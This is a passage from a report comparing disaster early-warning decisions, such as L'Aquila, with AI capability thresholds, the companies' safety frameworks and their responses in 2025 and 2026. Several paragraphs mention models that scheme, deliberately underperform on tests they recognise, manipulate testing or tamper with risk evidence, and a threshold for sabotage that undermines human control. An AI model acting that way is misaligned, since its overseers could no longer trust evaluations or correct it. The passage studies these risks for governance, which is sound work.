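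The split between the people in danger and the people with the power to act was widest in Somalia, where those who were starving had no vote in the countries that decided whether to pay for aid. At Pinatubo, some of the people with authority were in danger themselves, including the commanders at Clark Air Base. Sharing the danger can't explain the whole difference in response, since Armero's mayor was in danger too and died in the mudflow. An AI company that tests its own model also controls the response to a warning, but much of the harm from a delay could fall on people outside the company.

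### What do politicians gain by waiting?

A politician who funds aid early spends money on a crisis that voters can't see. Bailey argues that waiting avoids criticism for waste and leaves open the chance of credit for a rescue, provided nobody can blame the politician for the delay. One aid worker struggled to persuade a reporter to visit Niger before the food crisis of 2010, because there were no dead cattle to film. After a different emergency made the news, a minister's office told staff to find "something to spend 10 million on by the afternoon".

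News coverage probably matters less than these stories suggest. Bailey cites an analysis of American disaster aid from 1964 to 1995, which found that coverage only marginally influenced whether the government responded. Foreign policy mattered most. Donors reacted slowly to Ethiopia's food crisis in 2000 and much faster in 2003, when the country had become a partner in the war on terror.

Voters may also encourage politicians to wait. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) compared federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness in American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness included flood control and earthquake planning. Healy and Malhotra modelled changes within each county over time, controlling for national swings, disaster damage and the previous vote.

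When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, even when a project started and finished within one presidential term. Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, not, for example, grants to local governments for clearing debris. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

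Healy and Malhotra also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of damage. A 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles, or $6.7 million, was followed by 0.105 per cent less damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each extra dollar. The $15 total includes savings in later cycles, after allowing for 6 per cent depreciation a year as flood walls wear out and 4 per cent interest because future savings are worth less than present ones.

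That is an average for past projects, and they caution that the next project would probably save less. The estimate also has little to do with warnings, because spending meant to improve emergency response, such as training and contingency planning, had no clear effect on damage. The savings came from other kinds of preparedness. The damage figures covered only property and crops, so the estimate leaves out any lives saved by evacuation.

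Survey evidence challenges the claim that voters don't care about disaster prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. Sixty-nine per cent would prioritise prevention over relief, and 20 per cent the reverse. Respondents also rated hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on disasters. Extra spending on prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much additional support as extra spending on relief. A follow-up survey in 2023, when Covid was less prominent, found similar priorities.

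Most of this evidence is about what people say they would do. Gilens and colleagues did find that voters approved 9 of 11 state referendums on disaster prevention (82 per cent) between 1990 and 2022, compared with 75 per cent of similar referendums on all subjects. But if one more had failed, the figure would have been 73 per cent.

The two studies are compatible if voters like prevention but rarely hear about it. Survey respondents learn what the governor spent, but a real governor's new drainage channel may never make the news. Politicians may also misjudge their voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief than preparedness. Evacuations are different because everybody notices a needless one. Neither study tested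 how voters treat a mayor who orders one.

### Reassurance before the L'Aquila earthquake

A long series of small earthquakes began in October 2008 in L'Aquila, a city in central Italy with many fragile buildings. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician who measured radon gas as a hobby, told the authorities on 29 March 2009 that a strong earthquake was possible within a week, probably near Sulmona. Seismologists don't accept radon as a way to predict earthquakes, and Giuliani had the wrong town. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's civil protection department, announced that the state would prosecute Giuliani for disturbing the public, according to *Communicating earthquake risk to the public* (Alexander, 2014).

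Bertolaso then called a meeting of the Major Risks Committee, the government's scientific advisers. *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) quotes court documents on his phone call to Daniela Stati, a regional councillor. He told her the meeting was "more of a media move" and that "we want to reassure and calm people". He said the scientists would say that a hundred small tremors release energy and so prevent a big one.

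The committee met for an hour on 31 March. The six scientists agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes and that the tremors were unlikely to get stronger. One of them, Franco Barberi, added that a big earthquake would hit L'Aquila sooner or later, and that the only defence was stronger buildings and better planning. Stati thanked them for statements that would allow her to reassure the public.

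Most residents heard a simpler message, because broadcasters used an interview that Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, had given before the meeting. He said that there was no danger, that scientists considered the steady release of energy favourable, and that people would do better to have a glass of wine than to worry. The claim about energy matches what Bertolaso said in his phone call, but it doesn't appear in Imperiale and Vanclay's outline of what the scientists said.

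At 3:32 a.m. on 6 April, after several strong tremors in the preceding hours, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Alexander investigated the case of a family of three who had gone outside after one of the tremors. The parents followed official advice to go back to bed and died when their building collapsed, while their daughter slept in the car and survived. Sleeping in the car is such a small inconvenience that it is worthwhile even when a deadly earthquake is very unlikely. Nobody had to order or fund this precaution, but the official reassurance discouraged it.

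In October 2012, a court convicted the six scientists and De Bernardinis of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecutors had accused the seven of giving the public "incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information" that had led some people to stay indoors. Many scientists abroad believed that Italy had punished them for failing to predict an earthquake, which Alexander shows was a misunderstanding. Some 5,000 had signed a petition against the charges before the verdict.

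Amato notes in *Collection of writings on the L'Aquila trial and subsequent reflections* that an appeal court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to a suspended two-year term. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

The courts disagreed mainly about who was responsible for informing the public. The trial judge thought the scientists shared that duty and should have corrected misleading statements. He also faulted them for not considering the city's weak buildings. The appeal judges held that the scientists had only advised the department, which alone was responsible for what residents were told. Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed* reports that Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey thought the appeal verdict appropriate but said scientists still need to take responsibility for how others communicate their findings. The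 ruling seems fair to the scientists as defendants, but it also means that an adviser who hears an official misrepresent the science on television may have no legal duty to object.

### Does legal blame make experts warn more?

JURIST's *Italy court overturns manslaughter convictions of six scientists* (2014) reports that critics of the convictions predicted scientists would stop helping governments prepare for earthquakes. The Major Risks Committee resigned in protest after the 2012 verdict but returned within days to deal with an earthquake emergency in southern Italy. Alexander judged the information it then gave the public exemplary. This is a single episode, and Alexander, who knew all seven defendants, thought the trial had a sound basis.

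At L'Aquila, officials threatened to prosecute Giuliani for raising the alarm, then dropped the plan after the earthquake, and prosecutors charged the committee for reassuring people. An expert who fears both charges is safest making no public statement. The appeal verdict may strengthen that incentive, because it cleared the scientists who advised in private but not the official who spoke on television. American volcano observatories did something similar when they telephoned officials before issuing an alert that legally counted as a formal warning.

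Legal blame therefore probably makes experts say less in public, whatever it does to their private advice. This conclusion is based on a few cases, since nobody has systematically compared experts' warnings before and after the trial.

### Four ways to divide the authority

Papale notes that in most countries scientists advise and politicians or civil servants decide. Italy works this way. The division prevents scientists from imposing large burdens on people who never gave them that power. But officials can choose the message first and then use the scientists' reputation to support it, as Bertolaso did. Scientists may also assume that someone else will tell the public about the remaining danger. Papale believes that the two groups need to work together for years before a crisis to understand each other, and that this is difficult where officials change jobs often.

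Indonesia increasingly expects its volcanologists to recommend evacuations or the relocation of whole settlements. A mayor who receives a recommendation doesn't have to work out what an earthquake count means for the town, which might have helped in Armero. But the scientists then have to weigh lost harvests and crowded camps against the danger, and they have no special expertise in that. Their legitimacy may also suffer after a false alarm, because residents can't vote them out as they could a mayor. If the scientists disagree in public, as they did over La Soufrière in 1976, residents have to guess whom to believe.

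Local officials can act faster if they have the authority to act on a warning. In 2011, donor staff based in the Horn of Africa struggled to get significant money from their governments until the drought made the news in their home countries. Bailey recommends letting aid agencies' country directors exceed their budgets by a set amount when a warning arrives. At Pinatubo, the province of Zambales ordered people to evacuate two days before the alert reached its highest level.

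Formal power is little use without staff, money and a plan. Italian law made L'Aquila's mayor the head of civil protection, but Alexander reports that the city had so few arrangements of its own that the mayor more or less had to hand over to the national government. Local officials may also understand the danger least, as in Armero, where staff were told to sound the alarm "if necessary". They live among the people who would lose money from a warning, and after the 1982 notice at Mammoth Lakes it would have taken some courage for a local official to issue another.

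With an automatic rule, such as the flood trigger used in Bangladesh in 2020, nobody has to decide during the crisis whether to act. This protects officials from blame and leaves politicians less room to favour allies. Ethiopia's Productive Safety Net Programme, which gives cash or food to about 7.6 million people, is partly automatic. In a bad year it can draw on a contingency fund of up to 20 per cent of its budget, and then on a larger reserve. Evaluations that Bailey cites found that the programme helped to keep vulnerable households from destitution in 2011, but the larger reserve was slow to trigger.

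Rules are also rigid. A rainfall trigger does nothing about hunger caused by a war or a jump in grain prices, and an evacuation rule may lead officials to evacuate the wrong town. People may accept a false alarm less readily if the only explanation is that a number passed a limit, especially if they had no say in choosing the limit.

Automatic rules suit cash payments better than evacuations, which probably need a person who can account for a storm or a blocked road. When a person decides, it makes sense for scientists to publish their advice so that residents can compare it with what officials tell them.

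### Should officials have to explain why they did nothing?

Decisions to wait often leave no record, unlike orders to evacuate. Bailey therefore recommends that aid agencies name who decides, and record and justify each decision, including decisions not to respond. Like pre-commitment, this should shift blame from needless action to fatal delay. People who acted needlessly could show why acting had looked sensible, and people who waited couldn't claim that the warning got lost.

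There is no good evidence yet that such a duty leads to earlier action. WHO officials wrote down their reasons for not convening an Ebola committee in June 2014, but the memo was internal and the delay continued. Reasons that nobody outside the organisation can read may help a later inquiry but may not put much pressure on anyone at the time.

Publishing the reasons for a decision before anyone knows the outcome would also avoid disputes over whether the record was altered afterwards. The draft minutes of the L'Aquila meeting ran to two pages, while the formal minutes ran to five and carried the date of the earthquake. Alexander reports a claim by Antonello Ciccozzi, an anthropologist who worked for the prosecution, that a committee member admitted trying to alter the minutes in the hours after the disaster. Imperiale and Vanclay, however, found that the trial raised no doubts about the integrity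 of the formal version.

A duty to explain could also backfire. Officials might copy the same bland paragraph into every file, or act on weak warnings to avoid the paperwork. It would help to limit the duty to warnings that pass an agreed threshold, and to ask officials what evidence would change their decision and whether people could still get out by then. Under such a rule, Colombian officials in October 1985 would have had to write that they were waiting until an eruption was certain, and explain how Armero's residents would escape in the roughly two hours left by then.

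## What would count as a warning sign of dangerous AI capabilities?

Officials can explain why they ignored a threshold only if everyone can tell when an indicator has passed it. This is easy to tell with a river gauge, but no single measurement shows how dangerous an AI model is, so researchers and companies watch several indicators, from exam-style tests to crime figures.

### What the indicators measure

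*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects most of the readings below. The index score comes from *The Epoch Brief* of November 2026, by the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and OpenAI makes the GPT models.

| What it measures | Example | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Ability to carry out cyberattacks** | A 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Claude Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts (April 2026) |
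| **Knowledge useful for biological weapons** | Virology Capabilities Test | GPT-5.5 scored about 52%, human experts about 22% (April 2026) |
| **Automation of AI research** | Speed of AI progress compared with the earlier trend | 2.7 times as fast, for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
| **Length of task** | METR's time horizon | Close to the test's ceiling (May 2026) |
| **General capability** | Epoch Capabilities Index | 174, for Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) |
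| **Behaviour such as deception** | Experiments that try to provoke it | No agreed score |
| **Real incidents** | Cybercrime complaints to the FBI | 859,532 complaints and $16.6 billion in losses (2024) |

No model finished the network attack before 2026, so the six completions are a real change. But every attempt uses the same route into the network, so we can't tell from the test how often a model would break into a real company. The result also depends on how much text the testers let the model process. Raising that limit tenfold improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off, so a model that fails may succeed with a higher limit.

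The virology test covers practical laboratory problems. A high score suggests that a model has a lot of relevant knowledge, but not that a beginner could use the model to make a weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and manual skill. Uplift trials come closer to measuring that risk, because they compare what people produce with and without a model's help. In Anthropic's trials, written protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the company's warning level of 2. Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so both the rise and the fall may be due to chance.

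METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails it half the time. By May 2026 its test had only a few tasks that the best models couldn't complete, so the readings were becoming less reliable. The tasks are also mostly self-contained software problems, which are tidier than most real work.

Epoch's index combines many standard tests into one number. It's good for tracking trends, but it doesn't show which dangerous things a model can do, and models with equal scores can still differ in ability. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same on the index, but Astra averaged 17 points lower when Epoch's staff graded both on tasks from their own work (Epoch AI, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

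The figure for AI research comes from a similar index, so it can't show whether progress sped up because AI did more of the work or because the company bought more computing power. It also covers only progress made before Mythos Preview existed, so it can't show how much that model speeds up research.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites experiments on deception in which models schemed or deliberately did badly on tests they recognised. These experiments show that models can behave this way, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

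Incidents are the only direct measure of harm, but they come late and their causes are often unclear. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that public trackers of software flaws typically don't record AI's part in an attack, even when other sources confirm it. Earlier indicators leave time to act but are weak evidence of harm, like the early signs of a drought. Jackson and colleagues describe a capability as a source of risk, and the risk itself also depends on who attacks and how well the target is defended.

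### The thresholds in three safety frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) all set capability thresholds. OpenAI's is the oldest, but OpenAI confirmed in May 2026 that it remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
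|---|---|---|---|
| **Version** | 3.4, July 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 | 2, April 2025 |
| **Biology and chemistry** | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use catastrophic weapons. A higher threshold covers novel weapons. | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | High: gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with known threats. Critical: helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or does all the technical work itself. |
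| **Cyberattack** | No threshold | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | High: automates attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and use of important software flaws. Critical: does this unaided against many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a broad goal. |
| **AI research** | Could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly through automation | Has led to AI progress "substantially accelerating", or can do the work of any Google team that improves AI | Critical: produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
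| **Test** | No fixed test; the company argues its case in a risk report every three to six months | "Early warning evaluations", with an alert threshold for each critical level | Capability evaluations, summarised in a report |
| **Safeguard** | Filters, access controls and security for weapons; logging and monitoring of internal work for AI research | A recommended security level, and a written safety case before release | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too. |
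| **Who decides** | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | "The appropriate governance function" | The company's leadership, on advice from an internal safety group |

Anthropic separates its own plans from the measures it thinks the whole industry should take, which it says it can't commit to alone. Its plans for the lower weapons threshold include filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for finding ways around the filters. If the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors' models already pose, its board and a separate oversight trust must also approve the report.

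Anthropic also has a threshold that depends partly on where people use a model. It applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and are capable enough of subterfuge to make sabotage plausible. Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent is a lower-tier "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without extra safeguards.

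Google DeepMind recommends security levels to protect its models from theft. They rise from "2+" for weapons and cyberattack capabilities to 3 for speeding up AI research and 4 for fully automating it. The company can accept weaker security if it matches what others apply to similar models. Safeguards against misuse apply only to external release, while those for AI research also cover high-risk internal use. The framework's governance section doesn't name the person or committee who decides, so outsiders would struggle to find out who approved a release.

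OpenAI's reports on capabilities and safeguards are the basis for approving a model, according to The Decoder. The company doesn't always wait for proof that a model has reached a threshold. It treated GPT-5 as having High capability in biology without definitive evidence. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, then an upcoming model.

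### An alert before the dangerous level

Companies test models at intervals, so a model's successor could reach a dangerous level of capability before the next full assessment. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are meant to flag a model before that happens, early enough for staff to respond. The company may base them on test results, expert judgement and other information.

Suppose a score of 80 is dangerous, models are assessed every six months, and scores rise by 12 points between assessments. The alert threshold should be 68. A model that scores 70 is still below the dangerous level, but a later version could reach 82 before anyone checks again. If scores start rising twice as fast, the threshold has to drop to 56, or the assessments have to happen twice as often. These numbers are invented, because the framework describes the alert threshold without giving a score for it.

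When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and write a response plan, usually built around safeguards. If they judge that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. That makes sense if the original threshold was too low, but it also lets the company that would have to pay for the safeguards raise the threshold after a model has reached it.

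Anthropic once used a sixfold safety buffer in its testing. It dropped the figure in 2024 because, according to its changelog, the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

### From expected harm to a common threshold

Anterola and colleagues want minimum thresholds that apply to every company and that outsiders can check. For misuse, they convert each company's wording into expected harm, which is the number of attacks a year multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the harm each success does. They follow a six-step method by the risk researcher Malcolm Murray and colleagues. For cyberattacks it works like this:

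1. They divide cybercrime into ten kinds of attack, from password theft to national-scale sabotage.
2. They break attacks into stages, such as getting in, spreading through the network and stealing data. An attack succeeds only if every necessary stage does, so they multiply the chances together.
3. They estimate the harm without AI at $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion.
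4. They choose a key risk indicator, a measurable stand-in for the danger. It has to be hard enough that models don't all score near the top, checked by independent researchers, and relevant to real attacks. They pick the simulated company network.
5. They estimate what AI adds. Criminals attempt 50,000 ransomware attacks and similar takeovers of large companies each year, in their model, and AI adds 10 per cent. If 60 per cent of those 5,000 extra attacks succeed, at $4 million each, the added harm is $12 billion.
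6. They add up all ten kinds of attack, which gives $67.9 billion a year for a model like Mythos Preview that is open to the public. Then they adjust for who can use it. The total doubles if anyone can download the model and falls to $0.32 billion if only vetted customers have access.

They compare the results with $1 billion, a figure from California's AI law, although the law applies it to a single incident, not a year's total. To bring the results below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent (1/67.9) of what public access allows.

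The estimate of total harm without AI is based on outside research, and the 60 per cent figure comes from six of ten attempts being completed. Nearly everything else is the researchers' guess, including the number of attacks, the 10 per cent increase and the effect of vetting customers. Multiplying the probabilities for each stage of a takeover gives a success rate of about 8 per cent, a seventh of the figure the researchers use. They report this gap but do not resolve it.

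The total also hardly depends on the test result. For a model that never completed the simulated attack, the same calculation gives $49.9 billion, about fifty times the reference figure, so the total can't show where the threshold should be. Anterola and colleagues justify their threshold separately, on the grounds that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can complete the whole simulated attack at all within a fixed processing limit.

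To avoid relying on one lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the interval they chose, a single success is enough to meet that requirement. A model with a true success rate of 5 per cent would have a 40 per cent chance of triggering the threshold in ten attempts and a 92 per cent chance in fifty. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts, which they would fix in advance but don't propose.

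The method does not set a threshold for biology. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for anyone to measure a baseline, and no independently checked test covers the whole process from planning to release. Anterola and colleagues instead describe what a future threshold would need, such as evidence that a model doubles the chance of success by helping with the practical stages, where most attempts would fail.

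For AI research, they compare rates of progress. Anthropic's threshold is roughly a doubling of progress for a year, which adds (2 − 1) × 1, or one extra year's progress. OpenAI's is five times the normal speed for several months. If that means three months, it adds (5 − 1) × ¼, which is also one year. They adopt OpenAI's version, at least five times the trend for at least three months, as a minimum that fits every company's wording. Mythos Preview scored 16 points more than a model released 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year against a trend of 16.4, or about 2.7 times the trend, well short of the threshold.

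The two versions aren't really interchangeable. A year of AI progress at four times the trend would produce three extra years' progress without triggering the common threshold. A company could also delay a release to keep its measured rate of progress down, so the researchers suggest outside audits.

### Assigning responders and adding safeguards

A common threshold still doesn't specify who should respond, and it applies to one model at a time. Mehta addresses both problems with a scheme based on bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. Just as banks with riskier loans must hold more capital, companies that use riskier models internally would need stronger safeguards.

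In the scheme's reporting layer, company testers and outside researchers would send their findings to a government coordinator, who would rank them by severity and pass them to a group responsible for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, loss of control, or theft and sabotage. Each group would already have an agreed plan. The coordinator might also notice a pattern that no single company could, such as the same trick defeating the safeguards of two companies' models. Mehta suggests two US agencies for this role but acknowledges that neither has the power to demand reports.

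The other layer ties safeguards to three measures: how much damage a model could do, how thoroughly people have tested it, and how consistently it behaves safely under pressure. Mehta calculates the first as

exposure = compute × autonomy × reach

Compute is the number of calculations used in training. Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry. Mehta's example is an imaginary research assistant inside an AI company, with compute of 3 × 10²⁶, autonomy of 0.70 and reach of 0.15:

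3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵

The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so the model appears to fall below it. But the company has disclosed too little for anyone to be sure, and autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and reach 0.25. The scheme uses the upper figures:

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10²⁵

This puts the model in the strictest tier, so the company has a reason to disclose more. In a real case, the compute figure could come from the company's records, though someone would need to check them. Autonomy and reach would be matters of judgement, and the tier's boundary is a placeholder.

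Measuring autonomy against the industry's leader has another problem. If a competitor released a system twice as autonomous as the current leader, this model's autonomy score would fall from 0.70 to 0.35 and its exposure would halve, even though the model would be as dangerous as before.

The testing measure discounts hours from testers who work for the company or have limited access to the model. In the example, 1,680 hours of testing count as only 588, below the required 1,000. The model also scores 0.62 for consistent safe behaviour, below the minimum of 0.75. The company would have to restrict the model's network access, stop it from changing software that other systems use, add no new users, and pay for independent tests.

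Mehta anticipates the objection that these are "estimates layered on estimates" and could create false confidence, and proposes testing them in exercises before anyone relies on them. Testing them first seems right, because the formula's precision currently comes almost entirely from the compute figure.

### How well do thresholds measure danger?

Vague wording is the most common complaint. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. No company reached 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, and many used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Anthropic and Google DeepMind published their current frameworks after the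 study first appeared, but these still use words such as "substantially" and "severe". A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, similarly complains that the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work.

Anthropic replies that tests fixed in advance may miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that the best tests change too often to write into a policy. It also admits that its threshold for AI research "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it revised the definition twice between April and July 2026. Anthropic wrote in April that its wording on novel weapons, read literally, described "significant help" that many existing models already provided, and it changed the text in May. Google DeepMind accepts that its assessments will often be partly subjective because the science is still developing.

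These replies are fair about tests but less convincing about decisions, because a company can leave its choice of test open and still state who decides and what would make it stop. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, which suggests that much of the vagueness is already avoidable.

The thresholds also differ between companies, most obviously for cyberattacks. In April 2026 Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the simulated network, but only OpenAI had a cyber threshold. Anthropic would prefer outside bodies to judge every developer's case for safety, and Google DeepMind argues that some safeguards do little unless the whole industry adopts them. Neither position is a reason for the companies to use different definitions in the meantime.

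Tests also become less useful as models improve. Leading models score about 93 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and have reached the ceiling on written questions about biological threats. A low score on an easy test can help show that a model is safe, but a near-perfect score can't show how dangerous it is. Companies then have to rely on expert judgement or build harder tests. To assess a model's ability to do AI research, Google DeepMind may also use evidence of how much its own models are speeding up its work, a measure with no maximum score.

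The hardest problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anterola and colleagues suggest that this might explain why Opus 4.6 seemed less helpful than its predecessor in the biology trials, though chance could explain it too. If a model hides an ability, the result looks the same as if the ability were absent, and repeating the same test won't reveal it.

Anthropic offers no guarantee here, because AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". The company plans to examine models' internal workings as well as their answers, and to have people try to defeat its auditing methods. Its policy recommends that, once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, developers consider whether those systems have tampered with the evidence.

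## What has been done when AI warning signs appeared, and who could act?

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a model had reached, or might have reached, one of the company's own thresholds. Each company had a response ready, as it had promised in its safety framework. In the summer of 2026, all three disclosed that models had entered real organisations' computer systems during tests, and the companies had to work out much of their response afterwards.

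### Thresholds reached in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stronger safeguards against helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. These included filters that block weapons-related help and tighter security against theft of the model. In its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, the company explained that it had clearly ruled out this danger for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4. It had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous.

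On 17 July 2025, OpenAI gave its first High rating in biology to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI called the rating precautionary and admitted it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It had warned in June that upcoming models would probably reach this level, so its staff had at least a month to prepare.

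Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. It later disclosed in a technical report that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. In August, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an alert threshold for weapons knowledge.

| Sign | Promised response | Actual response | Delay |
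|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic couldn't rule out weapons help from Claude Opus 4** | Stronger safeguards and security | Both in place at release | None after release |
| **OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology** | Safeguards before release | Safeguards in place at release | None after release |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro reached Google's cyber alert threshold** | An assessment and a response plan | More frequent tests and faster work on safeguards | Public learned of the alert more than three weeks after release |

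The absence of delay in the first two cases is weak evidence that the companies responded quickly, because a company decides both when a model counts as having reached a threshold and when to release it, and so can always make the two dates coincide. It would be fairer to measure the delay from the first internal result that worried somebody, but outsiders rarely see that result. Still, two companies added safeguards before they were sure they needed them, whereas neither the donors in Somalia nor the Colombian government acted before they were sure.

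### Did the companies loosen their rules?

Some rules got weaker as models approached the thresholds. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that was about to apply. The standard no longer had to protect the model from sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee with access to the relevant systems. Anthropic planned to develop protections against such insiders while preparing for its next, stricter level. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, criticised the company for making the change quietly.

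OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, three months before the first High rating in biology. The new version let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce any relaxation, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, saying its usage rules were a better way to handle it.

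Anthropic made the largest change. Its original policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026, version 3 replaced this commitment with plans for the company and separate recommendations for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while its competitors went ahead.

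Kaplan's argument is reasonable if a pause by one company only changes which company builds the dangerous model. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and the main change since then was that models had come closer to being dangerous. A pre-commitment is useful because it binds people when it becomes hard to keep. If a company can withdraw it at that point, outsiders should treat it as a statement of current intentions.

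Some changes made the rules stricter. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, and Anthropic's revision introduced regular risk reports. The timing of the weaker rules suggests that cost influenced them, but it doesn't prove that any company changed a rule to let a particular model through.

### Was the caution over biology a mistake?

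In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

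This is better evidence about novices than any exam-style test, and it suggests that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. It doesn't contradict Anthropic's own trials, because those scored only written protocols, and many of the novices' difficulties were presumably with the manual work.

However, the trial can't rule out a smaller danger. Only about nine people completed the core tasks, four of them with AI. If AI had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant either.

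Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide on safeguards in May and July 2025, months before anyone had these results. Their tests couldn't rule out serious harm. The safeguards would impose fairly small burdens (extra computing, security work and some refused questions from legitimate biologists) and might prevent a catastrophe. By the cost-loss rule, even a low probability of catastrophe justified them, so the caution was probably right even if those models would never have helped anyone build a weapon.

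The same caution would be harder to defend if it had meant cancelling the models. The trial is also a reason to check such decisions afterwards. If novices also gain no benefit in later trials with stronger models, companies should reconsider how well their written tests measure the danger. The 2026 result can't settle this for current models, which are far more capable than the ones the novices used.

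### The American order of June 2026

The fastest official action in this record was not based on a published threshold. The US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). On 12 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it had disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

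The department used export controls, which are laws meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this an escalation in the United States' use of export controls. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review of the security concerns, as Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The two models had been unavailable for 18 days. The government then also restricted access to OpenAI's models, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *‘All Together Now’ in AI*.

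So the US government could already take a frontier model away from its users within days, without a new law. But because the order was issued for unspecified security reasons, it gives other developers little idea of what would trigger another. The order also covered only access to finished models, so a company under such an order could keep training its next model.

### When tests reached real systems

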